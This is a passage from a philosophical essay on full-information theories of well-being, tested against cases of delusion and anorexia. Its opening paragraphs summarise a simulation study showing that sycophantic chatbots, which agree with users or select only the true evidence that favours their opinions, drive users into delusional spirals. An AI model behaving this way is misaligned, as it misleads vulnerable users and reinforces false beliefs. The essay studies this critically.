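With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were. Replies that are always sycophantic carry no information about the world, so the user's belief moves toward whichever opinion she happens to state at the start, which is false half the time. Another chatbot in the simulations made up evidence at random, without regard to her opinions. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at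 every level of fabrication, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of fabrication alone.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the spirals but did not stop them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still select which evidence to report. In the model, when the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot does so whenever at least one of the two pieces supports it, which is 64% of the time, so most of the true evidence she hears favors the false answer.

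Chandra and colleagues also tested a forewarned user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tries to work out from the conversation how sycophantic this one is. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above about 60%, spirals declined because the user could easily tell that the chatbot was flattering her. When they combined the warning with the restriction to true evidence, sycophancy still had a significant effect at 20% and above. The truthful chatbot misled forewarned users more than the one that fabricated evidence, probably because selective use of true evidence is harder to detect than fabrication.

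In these simulations, the user has no other sources, such as a doctor, and can't get bored and close the window. Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist delusion. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who started with the right answer might do better than someone who updates perfectly on every reply. But the model shows that ideal reasoning does not protect someone whose evidence is selected to agree with them.

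Martin would be worse off than the simulated user, since he starts out 90% confident in his delusion and would state it nine times out of ten. A warning might not help him. When the chatbot is extremely sycophantic, the forewarned simulated user learns to ignore it and stays near 50%, but Martin would stay near 90% if he did the same.

Who selects the facts therefore matters for a full-information theory like Brandt's, in which somebody has to decide which information is relevant to a desire. If Martin decides, he may ask for the neighbor's shopping receipts. If a therapist picks only the facts most likely to change his mind, Martin should discount them once he realizes this, just as the forewarned user discounts flattery. Nobody has to select facts for Railton's A+, who has all of them.

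### How real delusions resist evidence

Martin has so far been a good reasoner with unfortunate background beliefs. Some patients are harder to describe this way. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* reports the case of a young woman with the Cotard delusion, who went on believing that she was dead even though she agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she was doing both. Her beliefs fit together badly, and better reasoning would have pushed her to revise them. But she could have done so by concluding that some dead people talk, rather than by giving up the belief that she was dead.

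*A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) identifies 74 models that address this kind of persistence. Only two are mainly about why delusions last, while the rest are mainly about how they begin.

According to two-factor accounts, a delusion requires two things to go wrong. In the Capgras delusion, the system that recognizes faces may lose its connection with the system that produces emotional arousal, so a man's wife looks like herself but feels like a stranger, which suggests to him that she is an impostor. The second problem is that he doesn't reject this idea, which Coltheart and colleagues attribute to damage in the right frontal cortex that stops him from using new evidence to revise his belief. If they are right, giving him more evidence is useless until he regains the ability to use it. His wife would also feel like a stranger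 every time he looked at her, which would keep working against the correction.

Prediction-error accounts assume that the brain predicts sensory input and learns from the mismatches. On this view, the brain in psychosis gives the wrong weight to its predictions or to sensory input, so ordinary events become surprising, and a delusion makes sense of them. Once established, the delusion also influences how the person perceives later events. Lincoln and colleagues discuss a proposal that early interpretations come to dominate everything that follows, which would make the order of the evidence important. For an ideal reasoner, the order makes no difference, as Railton hoped. Martin would end up at about 2% after learning for certain that the laboratory was honest and seeing its clean result, in either order.

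A version by Corlett and colleagues is a particular problem for Brandt. In animals, a learned fear can fade when the feared outcome repeatedly fails to occur, which psychologists call extinction. But a reminder can also revive the old memory and let the brain store it again. Corlett and colleagues suggest that delusions persist because faulty mismatch signals keep reminding people of the delusion without disproving it, which strengthens it. Repeatedly confronting Martin with facts about his water might then partly remind him of his delusion and so strengthen it. Lincoln and colleagues are cautious about this account because researchers still don't know when a reminder strengthens a memory and when it helps weaken it.

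Other explanations appeal to habits of reasoning. Psychologists measure *jumping to conclusions* by drawing beads from one of two hidden jars and asking people to say when they know which jar it is. In a common version, 85% of the beads in one jar are one color, and the proportions are reversed in the other. People who jump to conclusions decide after one or two beads. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia*, describe the association between this habit and delusional ideas in psychosis as small to moderate. Two beads of the same color already make one jar 97% likely, so deciding then is hasty but not absurd. Hastiness may help explain why someone adopts a delusion, but a person who needs so little evidence should also abandon it quickly.

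A *bias against disconfirming evidence* seems to better explain why delusions persist. In the usual experiments, people rate several interpretations of a short scene, then rate them again as new details make the one that first seemed likely implausible. People with the bias change their ratings too little. But Lincoln and colleagues find even the correlation between this bias and delusions unconvincing. They add that nobody has yet shown that reducing any of the proposed biases or deficits markedly changes how long delusions last. Healthy people also cling to beliefs, so a delusion may not need a marked cognitive deficit to persist.

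On many of the models, delusions also benefit the person who holds them. An explanation brings relief to someone who is confused and frightened, and it may protect self-esteem or restore a sense of control. Avoidance then prevents the person from finding out that the explanation is wrong. Martin never drinks from the tap, so he never finds that he can drink from it and stay well. On another model, people weigh how bad each of two possible mistakes would be. If wrongly trusting the water could kill him and wrongly distrusting it means buying a few bottles a week, Martin has a motive to keep believing in the poison on modest evidence. An idealization can correct what he thinks about the water without changing that motive.

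The kind of evidence may matter too. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes Miyazono and Salice's view that people with delusions respond normally to their own experience but give too little weight to what others tell them, and that they also tend to have few people to talk to. If this is correct, Martin might learn more from testing his water himself than from reading official reports. It would also explain a case in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, in which a woman kept believing that a man wanted to marry her after he told her on the phone that he did not love her.

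Lincoln and colleagues think no single explanation satisfactorily accounts for what happens in a person's mind when evidence challenges a delusion. So nobody can yet predict from a patient's diagnosis how evidence will affect the delusion.

### What talking therapies achieve

Therapy trials come closest to a practical test of Brandt's idea. In cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis, therapist and patient examine the patient's beliefs together and look for ways to test them. Lincoln and colleagues conclude that both this therapy and programs focused on reasoning tend to have only small effects on delusions. A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would mean that the average treated patient does better than about 58% of untreated patients, compared with 50% if the therapy did nothing.

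Metacognitive training teaches patients to notice errors in their own thinking, such as jumping to conclusions. Chen and Gao report that such approaches measurably improve insight, which is a patient's awareness that they are ill, that their symptoms are symptoms, and that they need treatment. Treatments that don't aim at metacognition have limited and inconsistent effects on insight. Better memory, attention and planning would probably not improve insight much on their own, because the correlation between these abilities and insight is only about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation between patients. This is a reason to doubt that Railton's "unlimited powers of thought" would remove a delusion without the complete knowledge he pairs with them.

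The trials may underestimate how well Brandt's procedure would work, since no clinic can present every relevant fact at the perfect moment as often as necessary. They may also overestimate it, because real therapy includes a relationship with someone the patient may come to trust, and often help with anxiety, whereas Brandt wanted to use only facts and logic. If fear and the need for control keep delusions going, the parts he removed could be the ones that help most. Sennett considers it illegitimate to extract the cognitive elements from therapy in this way, and the small effects of reasoning programs partly support his objection.

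Newer treatments rely less on argument. Some help patients stop avoiding feared situations, so that they can discover for themselves that those situations are safe. Freeman and colleagues propose building a new belief in one's own safety alongside the delusion, instead of attacking the delusion directly. Lincoln and colleagues think that this belief, once established, might make it easier to learn from contrary evidence. A therapist might help Martin feel safe in his kitchen without discussing the neighbor.

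### What an idealization has to fix

To be sure of correcting Martin, a theorist would have to deal with the selection of his evidence, his reasoning habits, his auxiliary beliefs and the facts themselves. Selecting evidence fairly is the least intrusive of these, because it changes only the evidence that reaches him. But it guarantees very little, since he can remain 90% confident in his delusion after an honest laboratory test.

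Better reasoning changes more, but Martin could accept much of the change. He presumably doesn't want to judge a clean report and a dirty one by different standards, or to count both a letter and its absence as proof. Removing these inconsistencies might weaken the delusion considerably. It would not weaken a consistent suspicion of the laboratory, though, because Bayes' rule places few limits on the beliefs a person starts with. And if a patient's reasoning fails because of brain damage, improving it amounts to a medical cure, which goes well beyond teaching logic.

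Auxiliary beliefs are more personal because they include whom Martin trusts. Perhaps officials have lied to him before about something unrelated to water. His distrust would then be partly accurate, and it would affect how he votes, which doctor he sees and what he tells his daughter. A theorist who raises Martin's trust in laboratories from 5% to 95% overrules a judgment he formed over many years. Showing him good evidence that this laboratory is independent would be less intrusive, but he might not accept that evidence either.

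A theorist who replaces Martin's belief about the water with "the water is clean" has to change many of his other beliefs too. Otherwise, Martin will still believe that his neighbor hates him and that the laboratory is corrupt, and he will still remember years of strange tastes. If he is clever, he will infer that the poisoning stopped last week. To prevent this, the theorist has to replace those beliefs and Martin's interpretation of the memories, and may end up changing how he understands most of his recent life. Ruth would need even more of her beliefs replaced, perhaps enough to raise doubts about whether the resulting person is still Ruth.

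Giving Martin complete knowledge guarantees that his delusion is corrected, but most of the correction then comes from the theorist. For the answer to come from Martin, the theorist has to rely on fair evidence and on reasoning that Martin could recognize as his own. Under those conditions, some people in Martin's position would remain as sure of the poison as before, and the theory would have to count prosecuting the neighbor as part of their good.

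## What a fully informed advisor would want for a deluded person

On Railton's theory, Martin's good depends on what Martin-Plus would want for him, not on how Martin himself would respond to evidence. Martin-Plus knows that the water is clean, but the delusion can still affect what he wants for Martin, because Martin still has it and is frightened tonight.

### Why the advisor's own wants are the wrong ones

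Railton first idealizes Martin and then asks what Martin-Plus would want himself to want or seek if he were in Martin's actual condition. A simpler theory would skip the second step and identify Martin's good with whatever Martin-Plus wants for himself.

The simpler theory fails when someone needs something only because of a defect that the idealization removes. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and could take a logic course. His ideal self reasons perfectly and doesn't want to take the course, so the simpler theory implies that the man has no reason to take it either. Similarly, Martin-Plus has no use for bottled water or an appointment with a psychiatrist, but Martin might benefit from both. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. It is the mistake of explaining something about a person by what would be true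 under certain conditions, when those conditions would change that thing.

Michael Smith makes the point with an example adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racket. A rational version of her would go over and shake the opponent's hand, but if the actual player went over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. If she treats her rational self as an example to follow, she should go over, but if she treats it as an advisor who knows how angry she is, she should leave the court and calm down, which is clearly better.

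The idea of being in someone else's position can still mislead. Sušnik quotes Richard Hare's question about imagining oneself in another person's shoes: "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" The same question applies to delusions. If Martin-Plus imagines standing in Martin's kitchen without the delusion, he is not in Martin's position, because the delusion is what makes the kitchen frightening. But if he takes on the delusion, he is no longer fully informed. So he has to stay fully informed and form wishes about a Martin who is still deluded.

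Railton thinks that the facts behind these wishes, rather than the wishes themselves, determine what is good for a person. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because he is dehydrated and because of how various drinks would affect him. Lonnie-Plus knows these facts and therefore wants him to have clear fluids. Railton compares this to the chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. If the chance is one in five, an ideally informed observer will say so, but the laws of physics, not the observer's opinion, make it one in five. What is good for Martin depends partly on his fear, even though nothing in his water justifies it.

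### Bottled water for tonight

Suppose Martin runs out of bottled water one evening. He won't drink from the tap, so without bottles he will go thirsty and lie awake. Martin-Plus might give 10 to a night in which Martin calmly drinks tap water, 8 to a night with bottled water and 2 to a thirsty, frightened night. He knows the first won't happen, so he would want Martin to have bottled water, even though he also knows it is no safer than tap water.

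Martin's daughter is deciding whether to bring him some bottles, but she doesn't know what he would do without them. If *p* is the probability that he would end up drinking calmly from the tap, leaving him without bottles is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 8 only if *p* is above 75%. After years of watching him avoid the tap, she is unlikely to think it is that high, so she should bring the bottles.

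The advice may differ in the long run. Railton ties a person's good to a particular time, so bottled water can be good for Martin tonight and bad for him as a permanent arrangement. Avoiding the tap also helps sustain the delusion. Suppose this effect lowers the value of a night with bottled water from 8 to 4. Leaving him without bottles is then better if *p* is above 25%. Martin-Plus might want Martin to have bottles this week and to test the water himself next month. He would also know whether an official report would reassure Martin or make him more suspicious, and would not want Martin to see a report that would make him more suspicious.

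Martin-Plus would usually oppose the prosecution, since there was no crime and Martin would spend years on a case he was bound to lose. But if a complaint to the police would calm Martin for months, and the police would file it and do nothing, Martin-Plus might want him to complain. That would be unfair to the neighbor, but the theory is only about what is good for Martin. Railton accepts that people may have an interest in things others find wrong or repulsive, and he would rather call such things morally bad than deny that they could ever be good for anyone.

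### Accommodating and endorsing

Accommodating a delusion means treating it as one of the person's circumstances, as a host might shut the dog in another room because a guest is afraid of dogs. Endorsing it means treating it as true, or treating the wants that depend on it as worth satisfying for their own sake. Martin-Plus accommodates Martin's delusion when he wants Martin to have bottled water. He would see no point in the bottles if the delusion were going to vanish harmlessly before bedtime.

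Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, gives a rule for deciding which parts of a person's psychology the advisor must take as given. Some desires, such as a sudden craving for pickles, do not rest on other desires, and the advisor has to accept them as part of the circumstances. Other desires depend on reasoning from a further desire, and the advisor can disregard them if the reasoning is faulty or relies on a false belief. The circumstances also include what the person can do. The advisor can therefore disregard Martin's desire for bottled water, because it rests on his desire for safety and a false belief about the tap. But if Martin can't bring himself to drink from the tap, the advisor has to take into account that he will only drink bottled water.

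The rule is less helpful for Ruth. She wants to carry out her mission for its own sake, so the desire does not seem to rest on any other. The advisor would then have to accept it just as it would a craving for pickles, which comes close to endorsing the delusion. Tubert could reply that Ruth's desire rests on a more general desire to do what God asks, together with a belief about what God has asked. Whether this is true of Ruth depends on how generally we should describe her goal, and the facts may not determine that.

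Suppose Ruth-Plus knows there is no mission. She would probably want Ruth to keep visiting the hospice and to stop fasting before it harms her. She might want Ruth to lose her belief in the mission soon if Ruth would then find other work that she loved, but to keep it if losing it would leave Ruth in a despair that nobody could relieve. So an advisor who is completely free of a delusion can still recommend preserving it.

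Railton's formula is awkward here because it concerns what the advisor wants the person to want. Ruth-Plus might want Ruth to keep wanting to carry out the mission because this desire gets her out of bed, even though Ruth will never fulfill it. Taken literally, the formula then implies that carrying out the mission is good for Ruth, when it is the desire that benefits her. Railton could reply that carrying out the mission would be good for her only for the sake of other things, such as company and a sense of purpose. It would be simpler to ask what Ruth-Plus wants to happen to Ruth.

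### Whether the advisor can speak for the person

Several philosophers doubt that an ideal advisor has the authority to speak for the actual person. Sobel writes, in a passage that Sušnik quotes, that idealization "turns us into such different creatures" that the same things are unlikely to be good for both. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the laborer. Railton can answer this version of the objection, because the advisor knows that the laborer would not benefit from working on the problem and so would not want it for him.

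But it is unclear how the advisor gets from his own desires to wishes for someone else. Shemmer points out that when a man wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, this reflects the man's goals, not the neighbor's good. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the actual self, we would conclude that he perversely wanted the actual self to suffer. The theory therefore relies on the advisor's goodwill. A theorist can't just stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, because being benevolent toward people means trying to promote their good, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

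The advisor might even despise the actual self and wish it dead. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, Gwern attributes this possibility to Sobel (1994) and dismisses it as projecting human reactions onto an idealized being. That seems too quick, since Railton's advisor is an idealized human and Railton does not specify his temperament. The worry is also more serious for delusions than for ordinary mistakes. Lonnie-Plus has no reason to be ashamed of Lonnie for being dehydrated, but Martin-Plus might be deeply ashamed that Martin has spent years accusing an innocent neighbor, and might want Martin kept out of sight.

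The second step of Railton's construction provides some protection, because Martin-Plus has to consider what he would want if he were in Martin's place. Someone who knew he would wake up tomorrow with Martin's delusion would put bottled water in the fridge tonight, whatever he thought of people who needed it. But this protection is incomplete, because Ruth-Plus might be so appalled by the thought of being Ruth that she would rather not exist. Only evidence from real people, such as recovered patients, could show how common that reaction is.

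Connie Rosati objects that people may not care about what their advisors care about. Norlin gives the example of a person who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how they feel. But if she lacks empathy, her advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. This objection has little force in Martin's case, because he and Martin-Plus both want him to be safe and near his daughter, and they disagree mainly about the water. Ruth and Ruth-Plus also disagree about a fact, but the objection is much stronger for Ruth because her strongest desire depends on that fact.

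### Knowing what it is like to be deluded

Rosati and Sobel also argue that a fully informed advisor is impossible. To be fully and vividly informed, the advisor would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Norlin contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which does not require acquiring new tastes. Someone choosing between a life of caring about other people's feelings and one of stubbornly ignoring them is deciding what kind of person to be. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

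Sobel considered two ways the advisor might learn about the lives. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But she would then bring memories to each life that the actual person would not have, so she would not experience it as that person would. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Then her judgments from within different lives might contradict one another, and it is unclear how she should combine them.

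Delusions are an extreme case of this problem. To know Martin's fear vividly, an advisor has to know what it is like to be certain that the tap water is poisoned. If the advisor remembers all along that it is clean, he is more like someone watching a frightening film. If he forgets, he is deluded himself until something restores his knowledge. This second way is conceivable, since some people recover from delusions and remember what they were like. Gwern reports that Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories by arguing that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate conflicting points of view.

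Other defenders think the advisor needs less. Anton Tupa argues that someone who knows the facts about a life can assess it without adopting its point of view. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and settle for a rough ranking, as people do with flavors of ice cream. These replies seem good enough for the bottles, since Martin-Plus only needs to know that Martin will be very frightened without them. They are less convincing when Ruth-Plus has to compare Ruth's life with and without the mission, because so much depends on what her devotion is worth to her while she feels it. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. That may be right about Ruth, but it would leave her without advice.

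The form of the information matters too. In a 1988 article on Brandt, David Velleman argued that the same fact can be represented in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and that these may affect what people want differently. The phrase "full information" does not specify which representation is right. Don Loeb added in 1995 that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that the advisor's judgments might change as the advisor learned more.

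A theorist who stipulates that Martin-Plus knows the water is clean avoids this difficulty for that belief, but not for the related desires. If Martin-Plus first learned how kind the neighbor had been, he might want Martin to apologize, but if he first relived Martin's years of terror, he might only want Martin to move away. The difficulty is worst for a theorist who relies on exposing Martin to evidence, because what a deluded person hears first may determine whom he trusts afterward.

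### Advisors closer to the actual person

One reply to these objections is to give the advisor less information. Mark Murphy suggests a theory with a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's arguments. Norlin proposes defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Requiring less information works well for Lonnie, who would understand dehydration as soon as a doctor explained it.

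Limiting the advisor to what Martin can know may bring the delusion back. If Martin cannot believe that his water is clean, the advisor will also believe it is poisoned, and may want the neighbor prosecuted. Relieving Martin's distress might help, since fear can keep a delusion going, but it might not be enough. A theorist could also say that Martin can know whatever he would know after successful treatment. The advisor would then be free of the delusion, but would again be quite different from the actual Martin.

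Another reply is to choose an advisor who resembles the person as closely as possible. Bernard Williams held that people's reasons for action depend on what they could come to want by reasoning soundly from their existing motives. He thought that problems of this kind could always arise as long as the improved person differed at all from the actual one. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge the success of a person's life must not be completely alien to that person. But the closest possible advisor would share the delusion.

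Williams himself thought that we should correct errors of fact when deciding what a person has reason to do. A man who thinks a bottle of poison contains water has no reason to drink from it, even if he wants to. One could therefore imagine an advisor who keeps Martin's temperament, his love for his daughter and even his distrust of officials, but not his mistaken beliefs about the poisoning. This would change many of his beliefs about the neighbor and the laboratory, but few of the things he values for their own sake, so the advisor would still be recognizably Martin. But correcting Ruth's mistake would change what she values most, so no advisor could be both similar to her and free of the delusion.

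Beaulieu suggests a partial solution. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are among those motives. If Ruth has always wanted to be honest with herself, Ruth-Plus could appeal to that ideal in wanting her to give up the mission. But if Ruth has always admired people who keep their faith whatever the evidence, the same approach would lead Ruth-Plus to want her to keep the mission.

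The theory of well-being in Tiberius's *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* does not rely on a fully informed self, an ideal that critics have found alienating or even incoherent. It holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfills values that suit her emotionally, that she can realize together and that she sees as making her life go well. Whether she fulfills them is not simply up to her, and Tiberius notes that seriously deluded people can fail to get what they want without knowing it. Martin is in the opposite position, since he values safety and has it without knowing it. The theory would presumably exclude Ruth's mission because she cannot realize it, and a good life for her would then depend on her remaining values. An advisor using the theory could recommend the hospice without having to imagine being Ruth-Plus.

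### When the person takes the advisor for an impostor

If Martin-Plus could appear in Martin's kitchen and tell him that the water was clean, Martin might decide that the neighbor had sent an impostor. He might not trust an inner voice either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with delusions of passivity, who feel that something else controls them, may not recognize a thought as their own.

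Rosati imagines someone who learns what her fully informed self would want and objects that this self is "not really her". If she understands exactly how that self came about and still does not care what it wants, she is questioning the theory itself. Martin, however, is simply wrong about who his visitor is, and a theorist who discounts his belief about the water can discount this belief on the same grounds. Shemmer reports that Rosati is unsure how strong her objection is, since an informed self may have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better view of things. Martin-Plus does address Martin's concern for safety. Ruth might accept that her visitor is her informed self and still refuse advice from a woman who has lost the calling, and correcting her facts would not answer that refusal.

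Robert Johnson describes a man who wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His ideal self would want him to seek medical help, but the man can't seek it for that reason, because he doesn't think anything is wrong with him. Johnson uses the case against the advice model of reasons for action, which he thinks fails to connect reasons with motivation. Williams allowed that some unconscious obstacle might have to be removed before a reason could move a person, and Sušnik draws on this in defending Williams. Tubert's advisor could take the man's limits into account and want him to do something that he is able to do. The man might, for example, accept a ride to the hospital if he thought the secret service required a medical examination. That would involve deceiving him, and the advisor would have to weigh the damage to his trust.

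Seeing a doctor could be good for this man even if he can't go for the right reason, just as clear fluids are good for Lonnie before he knows he is dehydrated. It is harder to say whether something can be good in itself for a person who can't care about it. Many philosophers think it can't. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this view and concludes that none succeeds.

Martin's case does not depend on who is right, because he cares about sleeping well and being safe whatever he thinks of his visitor. Ruth may be unable to care now about a life without the mission. If she would come to love that life after losing the belief, she is capable of caring about it in the relevant sense, and it can be part of her good even though she can't recognize this yet. If she would never care about it, Ruth-Plus would know this and have little reason to want it for her.

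Shemmer proposes a more practical limit on advice, which is that someone the actual person reasonably trusts must be able to understand the case for it, even if the person can't. Otherwise it is an imposition and not advice. Martin's daughter could see why he should have his bottles and also talk to a doctor. For Ruth, the trusted person might be a priest who doubts the mission but understands her faith. The trust must be reasonable because a delusion can affect whom people trust. Martin might turn against his daughter and listen only to a stranger online who also believes in the poison.

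The daughter still has to guess what Martin-Plus would want. In the 2013 Oxford University lecture *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*, Tiberius warns that we don't necessarily know more about a friend's ideal self than the friend does, and that acting against people's preferences can itself harm them. If the daughter pours Martin's bottled water down the sink to prove a point, he may stop letting her into the house.

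## Harmful values that survive the correction of facts

Martin and Ruth would want different things if they knew the truth about the water and the mission. But people can also endanger themselves for something they value without being wrong about any fact. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with anorexia nervosa, a disorder in which people eat so little that their weight becomes dangerously low, yet intensely fear gaining weight. Some patients know that they are too thin, and some say that thinness matters more to them than staying alive.

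Nora is an invented patient who fits both descriptions. She believes her doctors and can explain what starvation is doing to her heart, but she would rather die thin than live at a healthy weight. Brandt's procedure would present her with facts she already accepts, and if her desire survived, Brandt would have to call it rational. Nora-Plus would know even more about starvation, but Nora might not consider any of that additional knowledge important.

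### What patients say about thinness

In 2006, Jacinta Tan and colleagues discussed their interviews with ten female patients, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. They wanted to know which aspects of a patient's thinking might affect her competence to refuse treatment. The patients also took a standard test of decision-making capacity and completed five short questionnaires about their symptoms.

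The interviews revealed difficulties with both how patients thought and what they valued. Some patients rejected medical advice because they believed it applied only to thin people, as Gadsby notes in *The Rationality of Eating Disorders*. Others had come to value thinness above almost everything else. In *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs*, Gadsby quotes one patient who called it "the most important thing in my life" and ranked it far above relationships. Another, when asked why being thin mattered so much, answered, "It just is, it's all I want." He also quotes a participant in a later study who had not cared about the risk to her life as long as she lost weight.

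Such values can become part of how patients see themselves. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, a paper on the ethics of this experimental treatment, lists several ways the disorder can impair competence. For example, patients may feel that anorexia is part of their identity, or be unable to choose recovery even if they want it.

Tan and colleagues proposed that some patients have *pathological values*, which come from a mental disorder. A patient with such values might understand the facts and reason well but still lack competence, because the disorder has changed what she cares about. The commentary *But I Don't Feel It* reports that the patients' scores on the capacity test did not correlate with the difficulties they described in the interviews. With only ten patients, the lack of a correlation proves little, and the interviews can't show how common these values are. But the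 patients' words are good evidence that some people rank thinness this way.

### The ideally coherent anorexic

Nora's values may still conflict. She may want to see her younger sister grow up, for example, which she can't do if she starves. Allan Gibbard ruled out such conflicts in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) by imagining an ideally coherent anorexic. This woman starves herself to death for the sake of her figure, knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. None of her other values gives her a reason to eat. An idealization that corrects false beliefs and removes inconsistencies would therefore leave her desire to starve unchanged.

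Gibbard held that calling a choice irrational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that forbid it. He could therefore call the woman's choice to starve irrational, but he would be expressing his own norms, which she could consistently reject. Sharon Street went further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values and that this woman therefore has most reason to starve. Street thinks this conclusion seems outrageous mainly because we picture an ordinary patient, who cares about many other things. Someone whose values all fitted with starving would be so unlike anyone we know that our first reaction to her might be unreliable.

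Street seems to be right that ordinary patients are different. According to *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, the patients Hope and colleagues interviewed experienced anorexia as a struggle and were not content with it as a way of life. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* describes how a strict diet can fit a patient's wish to push herself to extremes but damage her friendships, career or spiritual life. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four participants had difficulty telling what they valued. One of them, Shauna, felt that she wore two masks, one of which was her eating disorder, and no longer knew what she cared about.

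Resolving these conflicts through idealization could make things worse. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, observes that in extreme cases, patients who have to face the conflict between losing weight and living often give up the wish to live.

Suppose Nora's desire to be thin has a strength of 9. Her desires to see her sister grow up, to finish her degree and to travel have strengths of 4, 4 and 3, and she can satisfy them only if she eats. On Heathwood's simple theory, eating scores 11 − 9 = +2 and refusing food scores 9 − 11 = −2, so eating is better for her. Now suppose a theorist makes her desires consistent by removing every desire that conflicts with her strongest one. Only the desire to be thin remains, so refusing food scores +9 and eating scores −9, and the idealization has amplified the harmful value. Consistency alone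 does not require this rule, because a theorist could also achieve it by keeping the compatible set of desires with the largest total strength, which would remove the desire to be thin.

A theorist could also leave the conflict alone. *The ability to value* (2024) points out that most people facing a hard decision find that some of their values conflict, and nobody thinks this has to be cured before they can choose. If Nora's desires stay as they are, her sister and her degree still count in favor of eating. But on the simple theory, whether eating is better for her depends on how strong her desires are. If her illness has reduced the three other desires to a strength of 2 each, the theory implies that starving is better for her.

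### A false sense of size

Nora knows how thin she is, but many patients apparently don't. Gadsby argues that false beliefs about body size help explain why many patients keep trying to lose weight. People with eating disorders consistently choose a much larger body when researchers ask them which picture matches their own. Gadsby also reports that in a study by Moscone and colleagues, many patients with anorexia were already thinner than the size they named as ideal. If such a patient learned her true size, she would have no reason, by her own standard, to lose more weight.

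Family and doctors have usually told her already, without success. Gadsby's explanation is that she has misleading evidence of her own. Most people turn their shoulders to walk through a gap narrower than about 1.3 times their width. People with anorexia turn at significantly wider gaps, as if their bodies were wider. They also misjudge their size when they compare themselves with others, and many feel larger than they are. One woman told Gadsby that her stomach felt as if it extended five centimeters further than it did. These experiences recur throughout the day and are mostly too ordinary to notice, which may be why patients struggle to explain why they hold their beliefs.

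Many clinicians think that patients who "feel fat" are mislabeling something else, such as boredom, sadness or fullness. If so, correcting a patient's beliefs about her size would not remove the underlying feeling. Gadsby's view fits the precise physical descriptions that some patients give, though each view could be right about some patients.

If Gadsby is right, an idealization that relies on evidence is more likely to succeed with these patients than with Martin. Gadsby notes that people can resist an appearance when they know something has distorted it, as they do at a magic show. A patient may lack this knowledge about her own perception. Showing her that her sense of her own width is unreliable explains why she feels large, whereas telling her that she is thin contradicts the feeling. She might still feel large afterward, as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone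 who has measured them.

Correcting a patient's beliefs about her size would not always be enough, and Gadsby does not claim otherwise. He sets aside patients who judge their size accurately but have an extreme ideal. Even a patient who discovers that she has reached her ideal may want to stay at that weight, which could kill her. Her ideal may also have become thinner as she lost weight, much as people who earn more may start to want a higher income.

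Gadsby explains the value itself differently. He assumes that valuing thinness means believing that thinness is valuable, and suggests that people hold this belief because it benefits them, above all by making life simpler. Patients associate thinness with accomplishment, self-worth, uniqueness and moral superiority. Full information could correct some of these associations. If Nora expects people to admire her, she may find that they are horrified. But losing so much weight is difficult, so she isn't wrong about any ordinary fact if she sees it as an accomplishment. A theorist who says her belief in the value of thinness is false needs a fact about what is valuable, and many defenders of idealization deny that there are such facts independent of what people want.

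### Who decides that a value is pathological

Calling Nora's value pathological could avoid this difficulty, because psychiatrists could then reject it without deciding what is worth living for. But they would need a way to recognize a pathological value. According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics center, Tan and colleagues look at whether the value occurs together with the disorder. Almost all people who value thinness intensely have a diagnosis of anorexia, and they did not hold this value before they became ill.

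The first part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Psychiatrists diagnose anorexia partly by an intense fear of gaining weight and by how much a person's self-worth depends on her body. Anyone who values thinness above nearly everything else, and acts on it, is likely to meet these criteria, so the value and the diagnosis tend to occur together. The timing is better evidence because it doesn't follow from the definition. Still, new parents and religious converts also acquire new values, and we don't call those values pathological for that reason.

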